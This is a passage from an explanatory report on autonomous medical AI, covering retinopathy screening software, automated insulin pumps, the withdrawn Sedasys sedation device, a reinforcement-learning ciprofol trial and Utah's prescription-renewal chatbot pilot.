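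For comparison, certified photographers took wide, three-dimensional pictures of each participant's retinas through dilated pupils, covering more than twice the area in the software's images. They also made a cross-sectional scan of the retina, which shows swelling directly. Three experienced readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without knowing the software's result. This is a much harder standard than agreement with another physician looking at the same images as the software.

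The researchers could compare the two methods in 819 people, of whom 198 had more than mild disease.

| Measure | Result | Range of plausible values |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of people with the disease whom the software flagged) | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity (share of people without it whom the software cleared) | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |
| Share of patients for whom the software gave a result | 96.1% | 94.6–97.3% |

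The software's estimated sensitivity exceeded the 85% target, as the published summary says, but the plausible range extends below 85%, and the formal test only had to rule out a sensitivity of 75% or less. An almost identical version had reached 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity to a harder comparison, inexperienced photographers and a less selected group of patients, which makes the lower figure the better guide for a clinic.

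The 25 people the software missed mostly had less urgent forms of the disease. It flagged all 16 participants with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, in which fragile new vessels grow, but missed 3 of the 19 whose scans showed swelling at the centre of the retina. In three earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, though none of them examined the patients in this trial.

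About a quarter of patients needed the drops before the software could give a result. Ten of the 33 patients who never got a result had more than mild disease, so a clinic that sent such patients home would miss many cases. IDx paid for the trial. The lead author, Michael Abràmoff, founded the company and is its executive chairman, according to Digital Diagnostics (2023). An outside firm locked the software before the trial and denied the company access to both the software and the results until the data were final, which limits how much these financial interests could have influenced the results.

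### What 1,000 patients would receive

The trial recruited people with poorly controlled blood sugar to obtain enough cases, so about 24% of participants had the disease. A clinic with healthier patients would refer fewer people, and a larger share of its referrals would be unnecessary. The table applies the trial's accuracy to 1,000 patients who get a result, which would require photographing about 1,040 people.

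| | 10% have the disease | 24% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correct referrals | 87 | 209 |
| Needless referrals | 84 | 71 |
| Missed cases | 13 | 31 |
| Correctly cleared | 816 | 689 |

At 10% prevalence, the clinic refers 171 people, and only about half of them have the disease. The clinic should therefore tell patients with a positive result only that a specialist needs to check them. A negative result is much more reliable, since 98.4% of the people the software clears are free of the disease. But 90% of everyone screened is free of it, so the 98.4% reflects the low prevalence as much as the software's accuracy.

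Two reports from ordinary use suggest a higher referral rate than this. *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) describes clinics that referred 27.2% of patients. Drug-treatment clinics in Southern California found retinopathy in nearly a quarter of about 700 examinations, according to KFF Health News' *As AI Eye Exams Prove Their Worth, Lessons for Future Tech Emerge*. If the software were as accurate as it was in the trial, a referral rate of 27% would mean about 23% of patients had the disease. Alternatively, the software may raise more false alarms outside a trial.

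A negative result covers only diabetic retinopathy. In the trial, the software did not flag 6 people whose optic nerves had a shape that can indicate glaucoma, or 13 with signs that can precede macular degeneration. In KFF Health News, the retina specialist Aaron Lee warned that the software could also miss choroidal melanoma, a cancer inside the eye. Patients told that their eye test was normal may reasonably but wrongly conclude that they no longer need a specialist.

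### Why this step was acceptable

The FDA authorized a program that answers one question, with a cut-off fixed in advance, about patients who have no symptoms and no earlier diagnosis. A company can test such a program against a single standard. An AI that takes a patient's history and proposes a treatment is harder to test because its possible answers are far more varied. The screening program also determines only whether a patient is referred to a specialist or waits another year, and the specialist still decides on treatment.

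Without the software, many patients would have had no eye examination. FDA official Malvina Eydelman gave this reason when the agency announced its decision, noting that about half of people with diabetes do not see their eye doctor every year (Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*). Breast-screening software that clears a scan alone replaces two radiologists, whereas the eye software in primary care often examines patients who would have missed an appointment with a specialist. A 13% miss rate is easier to accept for those patients, although the risk is no lower for patients who would have seen a specialist anyway.

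In 2020, the American Diabetes Association included autonomous AI in its standards for eye screening in adults. That same year, the body that sets quality measures for American health plans began to count AI examinations towards its screening measure, so clinics could get credit for them.

Payment followed in January 2021, when the AMA added a billing code, 92229, for retinal imaging that software reads on its own. At first, Medicare's regional contractors set the price. Several paid $54.51, but the contractor for Kentucky and Ohio declined to match that (American Academy of Ophthalmology, *Medicare carrier underprices new AI screening code*). Medicare then set a national rate of $45.36, while private insurers paid a median of $127.81, according to KFF Health News. In 2019, the older codes for photographs that people read remotely paid about $16 and $37 (Retinal Physician, *Reimbursement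 for teleophthalmology for remote diabetic eye screening*).

### The maker's promise on liability

A family physician who cannot read a retinal photograph has little reason to accept blame for a wrong reading. Digital Diagnostics addresses this concern in a brochure stating that it "assumes liability for the performance of its AI algorithms". *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review, describes this commitment as contractual and exceptional.

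The public wording covers only "performance", which most naturally means a wrong result from adequate photographs of a patient for whom the FDA authorized the software. It does not obviously cover a clinic's mistakes, such as using the software on someone with known retinopathy, filing the result under the wrong name or never sending the referral. It might also exclude a missed melanoma, because the software does not look for one.

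The sentence in the brochure also sets no amount and doesn't say who pays for a physician's defence if a patient sues both the clinic and the company. Those terms depend on the clinic's contract with the company, which a physician should read before assuming the risk is gone, since such a contract does not normally stop a patient from suing the clinic. The promise still gives the company a financial reason to keep the software accurate and to discourage clinics from using it on the wrong patients.

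### Whether patients go to the specialist

A referral protects a patient's sight only if the patient goes. If the clinic in the example instead sent all 1,000 patients to a specialist and half of them went, a specialist who missed nothing would find 50 of the 100 cases. The software flags 87 of those cases, so using it gets more of them to a specialist only if over 57% of the people flagged keep the appointment.

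In many clinics, fewer than half of the patients referred for an eye examination attend, so the software can improve on referral even if many of the people it flags never see a specialist. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 to an AI examination at their diabetes clinic or to a referral with extra education about the importance of eye examinations. All 81 people in the AI group completed the examination, but only 18 of 82 (22%) in the other group saw an eye specialist within six months. At that rate, the software would get more people with retinopathy to a specialist than referral would if just over 25% of those it flagged attended.

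Of the 25 patients the software flagged, 16 (64%) went for an eye exam. Wolf and colleagues compare this with the 22%, but the two figures measure different things. The flagged patients had just learned that they might have eye disease, whereas the other group had only been told that they were due for a check, and none of those who went had the disease. The software was also less accurate in this study's patients, for whom the FDA had not authorized it. Judged against a retina specialist's review of the photographs, its specificity was 78.9%, which implies that about 15 of the 25 referrals were unnecessary.

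A trial in Rwanda isolated the effect of giving patients their results immediately. AI assessed everyone, and the researchers randomly assigned the 275 people with a positive result to hear immediately or after three to five days. Of those who heard immediately, 51.5% saw a specialist, compared with 39.6% of the others, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026), in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, pooled this trial with five other studies, including the one in young people. Patients in the AI groups were 1.89 times as likely to attend a referral appointment, but the plausible range is 1.18 to 3.03, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Some clinics had also added text reminders or phone calls to arrange the appointment.

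In the largest trial so far, which appeared in October 2026, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine and its partners randomly assigned 2,378 people at 24 hospitals in Tanzania to AI or standard screening. *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* reports that 35.9% of patients whose disease needed a referral saw a specialist within eight weeks in the AI group, compared with 18.2% in the standard group. Those who went waited an average of 10.9 days in the AI group and 36.9 days in the standard group.

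Patients in the AI group got their results and counselling face to face, while the others got theirs by phone, typically two to four weeks later according to the trial's protocol, *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*. If the eight weeks ran from the day of screening, the phone group also had less time to see a specialist. The trial supports replacing a slow service with a fast one. A physician who read the photographs on the spot might achieve much the same, but few clinics in the region have one. Even with AI, almost two-thirds of the patients who needed a specialist had not seen one after eight weeks.

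### More visits per hour

The software can also work inside a specialist clinic, where it decides who needs to see the specialist. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023) tested this at an eye hospital in Bangladesh that had three specialists and more patients than they could see. On 51 randomly chosen days, patients whom the software cleared went home without seeing a specialist. On the other 54 days, every patient saw a specialist.

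The clinic completed 1.59 visits by patients with diabetes per specialist hour on the AI days and 1.14 on the other days, an increase of 40%. That total includes 331 visits that the software completed alone. Excluding those visits, the specialists saw about 1.12 patients with diabetes an hour on both kinds of day. But the patients they saw on AI days had more complicated problems, and the visits completed by the software freed places for people who would otherwise have waited.

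The clinic completed more visits on AI days but did not schedule more treatments for diabetic eye disease (0.61 a day, compared with 0.70 on days without AI). The increase in visits also depends on a queue of waiting patients, so a clinic with fixed appointments would see no benefit until it offered the freed places to someone else.

### Slow uptake in the United States

Three years after the payment code arrived, very few American patients had received the examination. Modern Retina's *Study examines the use of AI–based detection of diabetic retinopathy* describes an analysis of records from 62 healthcare organisations, covering nearly five million people with diabetes. Fewer than one in 1,000 had received AI imaging by the end of 2023. Clinics used it 58 times per 100,000 patients in 2021 and 58.6 times in 2023. Over the same two years, the use of remote imaging read by people grew by 185%.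 Clinics evidently wanted to photograph eyes outside the specialist's office, but they mostly still had people read the images.

Private insurance claims also show low use. Zhang, Jin and colleagues, in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, found 14,133 paid AI services of any kind among 16 million adults from 2018 to 2023. One heart test accounted for three-quarters of them, which leaves at most about 3,600 eye examinations. Use has probably risen since, as the maker reported about 600 sites in 2024 and more than 1,000 by 2026, but these counts do not show how many patients each site examines.

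Money explains part of this. A camera can cost up to $20,000, according to KFF Health News. At that price, a clinic paid Medicare's rate would need about 440 examinations to cover the camera, before paying for the software or the operator's time. Atta reports that AI screening cut the cost of each diagnosed case by about 52%, but most of the saving came from patients and their carers spending less on time and travel, not from lower costs for the clinic that buys the equipment. A large health system can recover some of its cost when its own specialists treat the patients it refers, but a small independent practice cannot.

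Fitting the software into a clinic is another obstacle. Stanford took about a year to get the system through cybersecurity checks and connect it to the hospital's computers. Taking the pictures also uses time that understaffed clinics often lack (Steinzor and Armstrong, *Using AI to Advance Equity in Eye Care*, 2026). In May 2026, the AMA was still using its coding newsletter to answer questions about how to bill for retinal imaging (CPT Assistant, *Coding Clarification*, 2026).

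Photographs are also unusable more often in some clinics than in the pivotal trial. Three of the studies that Leigh and colleagues reviewed reported 29%, 35% and 58% of images as ungradable, whereas 4% of patients in the trial were left without a result. The clinics that reported 29% and 35% did not use drops to dilate the pupils. A clinic that refers every patient with ungradable images sends many healthy people to the specialists whose time it meant to save. The problem is avoidable, since the clinics in Atta's report obtained a result for 93.6% of patients while dilating the pupils of fewer than 2%.

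England's national programme invites people with diabetes to have their eyes photographed, and trained staff grade the images. In 2017–18 it screened 2.2 million people, or 82.7% of those invited, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*. American clinics that buy AI screening software still have to find overdue patients, photograph them and make sure they see a specialist.

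AEYE Health, which makes a rival autonomous system, has linked it to Epic, a widely used medical records system, so that staff can order the examination and receive the result there (Retinal Physician's *DR screening integrated into Epic EMR*). *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes Digital Diagnostics' test of a version that uses a cheaper handheld camera and needs only one photograph of each eye. That camera captures less of the retina, and with less contrast, so the accuracy figures from 2018 may not apply to it.

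## Machines that give drugs: insulin pumps and a sedation device

Machines that give drugs leave far less time to correct a mistake than software that screens for diabetic eye disease. The disease usually develops slowly, so if the software misses a case, the next examination may still catch it in time to treat. Injected insulin, by contrast, starts to lower blood glucose within about 15 minutes, and the sedative propofol works in about one minute. A clinician who reviews doses at the end of the week can improve the settings for later doses but cannot undo those already given.

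Insulin pumps choose doses for people at home, day and night, with no clinician watching. Sedasys, a machine that gave propofol during examinations of the gut, decided much less and always had a trained team beside it. Its maker withdrew it in 2016, three years after the FDA approved it.

### One cycle of the insulin control loop

In type 1 diabetes the body makes no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood, so patients have to take it. Too little insulin damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, and a complete lack can kill within days. Too much causes hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which can lead to confusion, unconsciousness and death.

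An automated insulin system consists of a sensor under the skin, a pump that delivers fast-acting insulin, and a program that sets the dose. The pump gives a small background dose all day and larger doses for meals or to correct high glucose. The sensor takes a reading about every five minutes, and the program recalculates the dose each time, about 288 times a day. A clinician typically chooses some settings, such as the target glucose level, but sees none of the dosing decisions before they take effect.

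Suppose the sensor reads 190 mg/dL (milligrams of glucose per decilitre) and the target is 110. The patient has reported a snack, which the program expects to add another 30. One unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose by 50, and one unit from an earlier dose is still active. The program first forecasts where glucose will settle if it gives only the background dose:

190 + 30 − (1 × 50) = 170 mg/dL

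That is 60 above the target, so the patient needs 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2 more units. If the program ignored the insulin already active, it would calculate 2.2 units, and glucose would fall to 60, below the threshold of 70 that clinicians use for hypoglycaemia.

The program then applies its safety limits, which in this example allow it to give only half the calculated dose at once and to have no more than two units active at any time. It gives 0.6 units and recalculates five minutes later. These limits protect the patient if the sensor is wrong. If the true level were 140 instead of 190, the full 1.2 units would lower glucose to 60, but half the dose would lower it only to 90. If the sensor stayed wrong and the program kept adding insulin, the two-unit cap would stop the fall at about 70.

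An hour later, after a brisk walk, the sensor reads 120. The patient has absorbed the snack and 1.2 units of insulin are still active, so the forecast is 120 − 60 = 60. The program stops the background insulin. If that dose was 0.9 units an hour, an hour's pause will eventually leave glucose 45 higher than it would have been, but perhaps too late to prevent the low. The pump can't remove insulin it has already given, so the patient may have to eat some sugar.

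Commercial systems use different limits and more elaborate forecasts, but they all have to account for insulin that has not finished working.

### From stopping insulin to giving it

In 2009, JDRF (now called Breakthrough T1D), an American charity that funds type 1 diabetes research, published a staged roadmap for automating insulin delivery, which it revised in 2015. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026) summarises the stages. Pumps would first stop insulin when glucose was low, then act on glucose forecasts, then set the background dose while patients reported their meals. The last stages would need very little from the patient, and some designs would add a second hormone.

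The first and safest step in giving insulin pumps authority was to let them stop insulin, which cannot cause an overdose. The ASPIRE In-Home trial (2013) tested such a pump with 247 people for three months. If glucose fell to a set limit and the patient did not respond to the alarm, the pump stopped insulin for up to two hours. Night-time hypoglycaemia, measured by depth and duration together, fell by 38%, and average glucose control did not get worse. The trial showed that a pump could act on a sensor reading while the patient slept, and that needless pauses did little harm.

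A pump that stops insulin only once glucose is low acts late, because the insulin already given keeps working. The next pumps stopped insulin when they predicted a low. In the PROLOG trial (2018), 103 people spent 3.1% of the time below 70 mg/dL with such a pump and 4.5% without it, a difference of about 20 minutes a day. Forecasts half an hour ahead were evidently accurate enough to act on. But a pump that can only withhold insulin does almost nothing about high glucose, which most patients have for much more of the day than low glucose.

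Giving extra insulin was a bigger step, because a wrong forecast could now cause the low blood glucose that earlier pumps prevented. In September 2016 the FDA approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first pump to raise and lower the background dose by itself. Its main study followed 124 people at home for three months, and none had severe hypoglycaemia. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement in glucose may have come from the extra attention participants received.

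The International Diabetes Closed Loop trial (2019) randomly assigned 168 people to the Control-IQ system or to a pump and sensor that did not work together. Control-IQ also gave correction doses without the user's approval, up to once an hour. After six months, its users spent 11 percentage points more of the day in the recommended glucose range than the other group, or about 2.6 hours.

A system called the bionic pancreas, tested in 2022, took over decisions that clinicians and patients had previously made. It needs only the patient's weight to start, then adjusts its own dosing. Instead of counting carbohydrates, patients report whether a meal is their usual size, larger or smaller. Clinicians can change the glucose target but not the doses.

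### Patients who built their own

Some patients built their own systems before these products were available. In late 2013 Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and Scott Leibrand connected a glucose sensor to a pump through a small computer that set the background dose. They published the design in 2015 as OpenAPS, more than a year before the FDA approved the 670G. Others wrote versions that ran on a phone. Many early builders needed old pumps with a security flaw that let an outside device send commands.

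Nobody had authorized these systems, and the patients who used them also acted as manufacturer and tester. In 2019 the FDA warned against unauthorized combinations of devices after one repeatedly gave a patient the wrong dose, causing an overdose that needed medical treatment.

The CREATE trial (2022) tested an open-source system by randomly assigning 97 children and adults either to use it or to manage a pump and sensor themselves. The table gives time in range, the share of the day when glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

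| System | Type of comparison | Without automation | With automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 670G (2016) | Before and after | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Control-IQ (2019) | Randomised | 59% | 71% |
| Bionic pancreas (2022) | Randomised | 54% | 65% |
| Open-source system (2022) | Randomised | 54.5% | 71.2% |

The table shows that patients had built systems comparable to the commercial products, but it does not show which system is best, because the trials recruited different people. The non-profit Tidepool later turned one of the home-built programs, Loop, into a regulated product, which now runs in a pump called twiist. Bellini (2026) reports in *Diabetes Dialogue* that the FDA cleared twiist in October 2026 for adults with type 2 diabetes who use insulin. In the 307 adults who tested it for 13 weeks, time in range rose from 57% to 73%.

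### Meals and fully automated dosing in 2026

Most systems still rely on the patient to report meals. Food can raise glucose faster than injected insulin lowers it, so patients get the best results by dosing before they eat. A program that has to detect the meal starts late. Ibrahim and colleagues reviewed 69 studies of programs that detect or compensate for unreported meals, and found typical detection times of 25 to 40 minutes. In one study with a 40-minute delay, patients spent less time in range than when they reported their meals.

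The programs also make mistakes. In the median study, they detected 88% of meals, and 93% of their detections were real. At those rates, a program would miss two or three of a patient's 21 meals a week and give one or two doses for food the patient never ate. Many of the studies used simulated patients, so the rates in daily life may differ.

Recent trials suggest that people can skip meal announcements with only moderately worse glucose control. Bellini describes the first test in people of MiniMed Vivera, a new Medtronic algorithm. Twenty-four adults used it for three weeks announcing every meal, three weeks announcing none and three weeks announcing when they liked. Time in range was 82.3%, 73.8% and 76.7%, respectively. Announcing no meals therefore reduced time in range by about two hours a day, while time below 54 mg/dL, the more serious level of hypoglycaemia, never exceeded 0.3%.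 These adults already had unusually good control, averaging about 83% time in range with their previous pump, so the result may not hold for patients with poorer control.

The open-source systems have produced similar evidence. *Fully closed-loop systems*, a 2026 article, describes a camp where 16 adolescents spent three days counting carbohydrates, three days giving rough meal announcements and three days giving none. Average time in range was between 80% and 83% in all three conditions. The trial was too small and short to detect a modest difference, and a camp with staff present is safer than home.

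Full automation may be easier in type 2 diabetes, because many patients still make some insulin. A Cambridge group tested a system that needed no meal announcements in 26 adults with type 2 diabetes who were on dialysis. The patients spent 52.8% of the time in their target glucose range, compared with 37.7% on their usual insulin, according to *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes*. One severe low occurred during the automated period, while the algorithm was not running. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials of various automated systems and found that time in range rose by an average of 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day.

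In October 2026 Breakthrough T1D updated its roadmap with a definition of a fully automated insulin delivery system. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, explains that such a system must work without requiring patients to announce meals or exercise, and that their glucose must be below 54 mg/dL less than 1% of the time. The definition also uses a narrower target range than before, 70 to 140 mg/dL. Its three classes of system must keep glucose in that range more than 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. The 50% threshold corresponds roughly to 70% in the older range.

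Vivera's 73.8% without meal announcements would probably satisfy the glucose requirement for the lowest class. But the roadmap also gives equal weight to quality of life and distress about diabetes and requires trials to enrol representative patients, and the Vivera study did neither. The quality-of-life requirement is sensible, because the main reason to stop announcing meals is to make life easier.

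### A voice assistant that adjusts insulin

Most people who take insulin for type 2 diabetes inject it rather than use a pump. A clinician usually changes the dose at visits three to six months apart, so finding the right dose can take a long time. In *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management*, Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) tested an Amazon smart speaker program that could change the dose every few days.

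Each patient's clinician first chose a starting dose, a target and rules for changing the dose. Patients then spoke to the device for about two minutes a day. They reported their morning glucose and the insulin they had taken, and the device told them how much to inject next. The researchers randomly assigned 32 patients at four Stanford clinics to use the device or receive usual care for eight weeks.

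| | Voice assistant | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to the optimal dose | 15 days | More than 56 days |
| Dose changes per patient | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Reached the glucose goal | 13 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| Insulin doses taken as instructed | 83% | 50% |
| Episodes of mild hypoglycaemia | 11 | 10 |

Fewer than half the patients in usual care reached the optimal dose before the trial ended, so their median time to reach it is known only to exceed 56 days. Nobody had severe hypoglycaemia, although a rare harm would probably not show up in a trial this small. The participants were also a select group. The researchers screened 330 people to enrol 32, and those with the voice assistant reported data on 50 of the 56 days.

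This trial is weak evidence that AI outperforms physicians, although Medical Economics lists it among the evidence that Emanuel and colleagues cite for that claim. The AI handled the conversation, but the program followed fixed rules based on published guidelines, and Nayak and colleagues state that they did not design it to decide doses independently. Patients did better mainly because their doses changed more than four times as often. A nurse who phoned every day and used the same rules might have done as well, but few clinics could afford one for every patient.

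The trial is better evidence for dividing authority among clinician, software and patient. The clinician approved a rule once, and the software applied it without further approval. Clinicians could follow the data online, and they changed the settings for 4 of the 16 patients. The patient still had to inject each dose and could refuse.

Relying on patients to accept each suggested dose can limit what a dosing program achieves. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a 2026 review, describes a trial of a program that learned from a patient's earlier meals and suggested doses. Patients accepted 78.7% of its suggestions, compared with 93.5% of those from an ordinary calculator, and the time their blood glucose stayed in the target range did not improve. The trial could not fairly test the suggestions that patients rejected,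 though they may have been right to distrust some of them.

### How Sedasys gave propofol

Patients often need sedation for a colonoscopy or an upper endoscopy, in which a physician examines the bowel or the stomach with a flexible camera. In the United States, a nurse could give midazolam and an opioid under the physician's direction, or an anaesthesiologist or nurse anaesthetist could give propofol, which wears off faster. Too much propofol stops a patient's breathing, and its label restricted its use to people trained in general anaesthesia. Ethicon Endo-Surgery, part of Johnson & Johnson, designed the Sedasys device so that the endoscopy team could give propofol without an anaesthesiologist or nurse anaesthetist.

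According to FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), a clinician entered a dose rate, and Sedasys calculated a first dose from the patient's weight, delivered it over three minutes and then continued at the chosen rate. It measured oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It regularly prompted the patient, by voice and vibration, to squeeze a handset. If the patient did not respond, the machine limited any increase in the dose.

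If blood oxygen fell to 92%, or breathing slowed, Sedasys paused the drug and later restarted it at a lower rate. If oxygen fell further or breathing stopped, Sedasys stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it. The machine could also increase the flow of oxygen by itself, but only the clinician could raise the dose of propofol. In this respect it resembled the early insulin pumps that could only stop insulin. The design was controversial because it left out the anesthesia specialist.

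The main trial, in 2007, randomly assigned 1,000 patients at eight sites to Sedasys or to the older drugs given by a nurse. Its primary measure combined how often, how long and how far blood oxygen fell below 90%. In colonoscopy, the average score was 17.8 with Sedasys and 98.8 with the older drugs. In upper endoscopy, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Colonoscopy patients also recovered faster with Sedasys, in 2.7 minutes compared with 6.3, and physicians were more satisfied with it.

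However, 12 patients on Sedasys became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with 5 in the other group. The numbers are small enough that chance could explain the difference, but some patients did not respond even to a painful squeeze of the shoulder. Sedasys compared well with a nurse using older drugs, but the trial had no group in which an anaesthesiologist gave propofol, so it could not show whether Sedasys was as safe as the specialists it might replace.

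### Refusal and approval

In May 2009 an advisory panel voted 8 to 2 in favour of approval with conditions, but the FDA refused approval in 2010. It objected that, given the episodes of deep sedation, letting more kinds of staff give propofol was not justified, and that nobody had tested whether the company's proposed training would prepare those staff to handle such episodes.

The American Society of Anesthesiologists had argued against the device before the panel and welcomed the refusal. The society said that safety data were lacking and that the machine could not prevent or manage loss of consciousness, according to *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* in Becker's Hospital Review. Anaesthesiologists also had an income to protect. *Healthcare innovation threatens anesthesiologists* (New Pittsburgh Courier, 2015) reports that they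 lobbied against the machine and described putting someone to sleep as an art. But the trial data supported their warning about deep sedation.

The company appealed, then withdrew the appeal when the FDA agreed to review the application again, as The Gray Sheet's *FDA To Re-Open J&J’s Rejected Sedasys PMA Without Dispute Panel Input* reports. The FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013 with strict limits:

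- The patient had to be an adult who was healthy or had only mild illness, and the procedure a colonoscopy or upper endoscopy.
- The machine could provide only minimal to moderate sedation.
- One trained member of the team had to manage the sedation and do nothing else during the procedure.
- An anaesthesia professional had to be on site and immediately available.

The company could try to get the last limit lifted by running two further studies. One would check how staff responded to alarms in 866 patients, and a single confirmed failure to respond would keep the limit in place. The other would enrol 7,430 patients to show that anaesthesia professionals had to rescue fewer than one in 1,000. The anaesthesiologists' society dropped its opposition after the company agreed to limit the machine's use, according to MIT Technology Review.

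### Why Sedasys failed

Ethicon announced in March 2016 that it would stop selling Sedasys, but denied that safety was the reason. The device had undergone a serious recall in May 2015, but ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* attributes it to unapproved cleaning methods that damaged the control unit's plastic, a problem unrelated to dosing.

The most direct evidence suggests that Sedasys failed for financial reasons. *The Sinking of Sedasys*, published by AORN, the American association of operating-room nurses, explains how the payments worked. Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per patient, while an anaesthesia professional cost $600 to $2,000. But the professional billed the insurer separately, whereas the hospital paid for Sedasys out of its fixed fee for the procedure. If a hospital moved 1,000 patients from anaesthesiologists to the machine, insurers would save at least $600,000 and the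 hospital would spend at least $150,000 more. For patients who would otherwise have had the older drugs from a nurse, the machine only added cost. The machine itself could also cost up to $200,000.

Clinical limits further reduced its value. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* points out that Sedasys could lower the dose by itself but not raise it, and that it worked too slowly for quick examinations. In the company's early studies, which included both procedures, the average procedure took less than seven minutes, and giving the first dose alone took three. Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara (2014) had warned in *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation* that endoscopy often requires deep sedation, which the approval did not allow, and that the machine might even raise costs. Many patients were also too ill to qualify.

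The effect of professional resistance is harder to judge. It may have delayed approval and deterred some buyers, and the requirement for an anaesthesia professional on site weakened the case for a machine meant to work without one. But the FDA had its own reasons for that requirement, and the hospitals that bought Sedasys had already overcome any local opposition. If opposition had been the main obstacle, those hospitals should have used the machine widely. But Loma Linda University Medical Center in California cut back its use to patients who were hard to sedate, because of the extra cost and set-up time. Virginia Mason in Seattle, by contrast, used it in more than 8,000 procedures and reported greater efficiency and patient satisfaction. Its head of gastroenterology said that the company had described the withdrawal as "driven purely by economics".

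Payment and clinical limits therefore explain the failure better than resistance does. Sedasys might have survived with the same software under different payment rules, because the insurers who stood to gain from it did not have to buy it. Jeffrey Apfelbaum, who chaired the anaesthesiologists' committee that reviewed the device, told AORN that its withdrawal was disappointing.

Insulin pumps were easier to introduce than Sedasys. They took over work that patients had been doing themselves, so no specialist lost a fee when the machine set the dose. Each new function also followed experience with a less risky one, whereas Sedasys combined a new machine with a new group of people giving propofol.

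### The ciprofol trial

Closed-loop treatment remains concentrated in diabetes. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, used language models to classify 8,532 AI trials registered in the US database ClinicalTrials.gov by the end of April 2026. In 184, the system could change treatment without a person reviewing each decision. Of these, 125 concerned glucose and only 10 anaesthesia or sedation. Others tested automatic control of oxygen, ventilators or drugs that raise blood pressure. Nearly all involve a measurement that the machine can check continuously, such as glucose.

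One registered trial tests a program with much more control than Sedasys had. The program doses ciprofol, a newer relative of propofol, during surgical abortion. It uses reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves its choices by trying actions and having the results scored. It monitors vital signs and signals of how deeply the patient is sedated, and raises or lowers the infusion rate from the start of sedation until recovery. No anaesthesiologist takes part in the dosing decisions.

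According to Rokach, the program keeps adapting to patients' responses. This would make it harder to evaluate than a fixed program, because the version that treats the last patient in a trial might differ from the one that treated the first. Developers can avoid this by freezing the program before the trial begins.

Experienced anaesthesiologists give the drug in the ciprofol trial's comparison group, so the trial can address the question that the Sedasys trial left open, at least for common outcomes such as depth of sedation and speed of recovery. Studying rare failures would take far more patients. If the true failure rate were one in 1,000, a trial with 200 patients in the automated group would have about an 82% chance of no failures in that group.

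## Prescription renewal by AI in Utah

Rare failures are also the hardest to measure in Utah, where an AI chatbot has handled requests to renew prescriptions since January 2026. Doctronic, which runs the chatbot, agreed with the state to transfer authority gradually. At first, physicians approve each renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. Later they check renewals after the AI issues them, and eventually they check only a sample. Seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, and no later status had been publicly reported by early December 2026. Utah therefore has some evidence about the AI's advice but none yet about how patients fare when it acts alone.

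A mistaken renewal is usually easier to correct than a mistaken dose of insulin or propofol. If a physician notices the next day that a patient should no longer take a blood pressure tablet, a phone call can stop the patient from taking most of a 90-day supply. But the Utah system covers nearly 200 drugs and does not regularly measure their effects, while an insulin pump continually measures the effect of one drug.

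### What Utah waived

State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals. In 2024 Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can temporarily set aside state rules so that a company can test an AI product, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. Margaret Busse, who heads the state's commerce department, told Fortune (2026) that the state hoped to learn where AI could help in "low-risk interactions in medicine", lowering costs and improving access.

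The terms appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 although it is still titled a draft. The state's licensing division promised not to enforce the law against unlicensed practice when the AI renews a prescription under the agreement, rather than giving the AI a medical licence. It also excused Doctronic from some duties of telehealth providers, including the duty to give patients access to their medical records.

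Under the waiver, the division will also not discipline a clinician who works for Doctronic for being the "named prescriber" on a renewal if the clinician relied on the AI and had no contact with the patient. Once prior review ends, a renewal could therefore carry the name of a physician who never considered the case.

Patients keep their right to sue if the AI harms them, and Doctronic must cover any claims against the state office or the licensing division that arise from the pilot. The office or Doctronic can end the arrangement at any time. The waiver lasts 12 months from signing and can be extended once, for up to a year, so the pilot needed an extension to continue past October 2026. The waiver does not cover federal law, and the agreement makes Doctronic responsible for getting any federal permission it needs.

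### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

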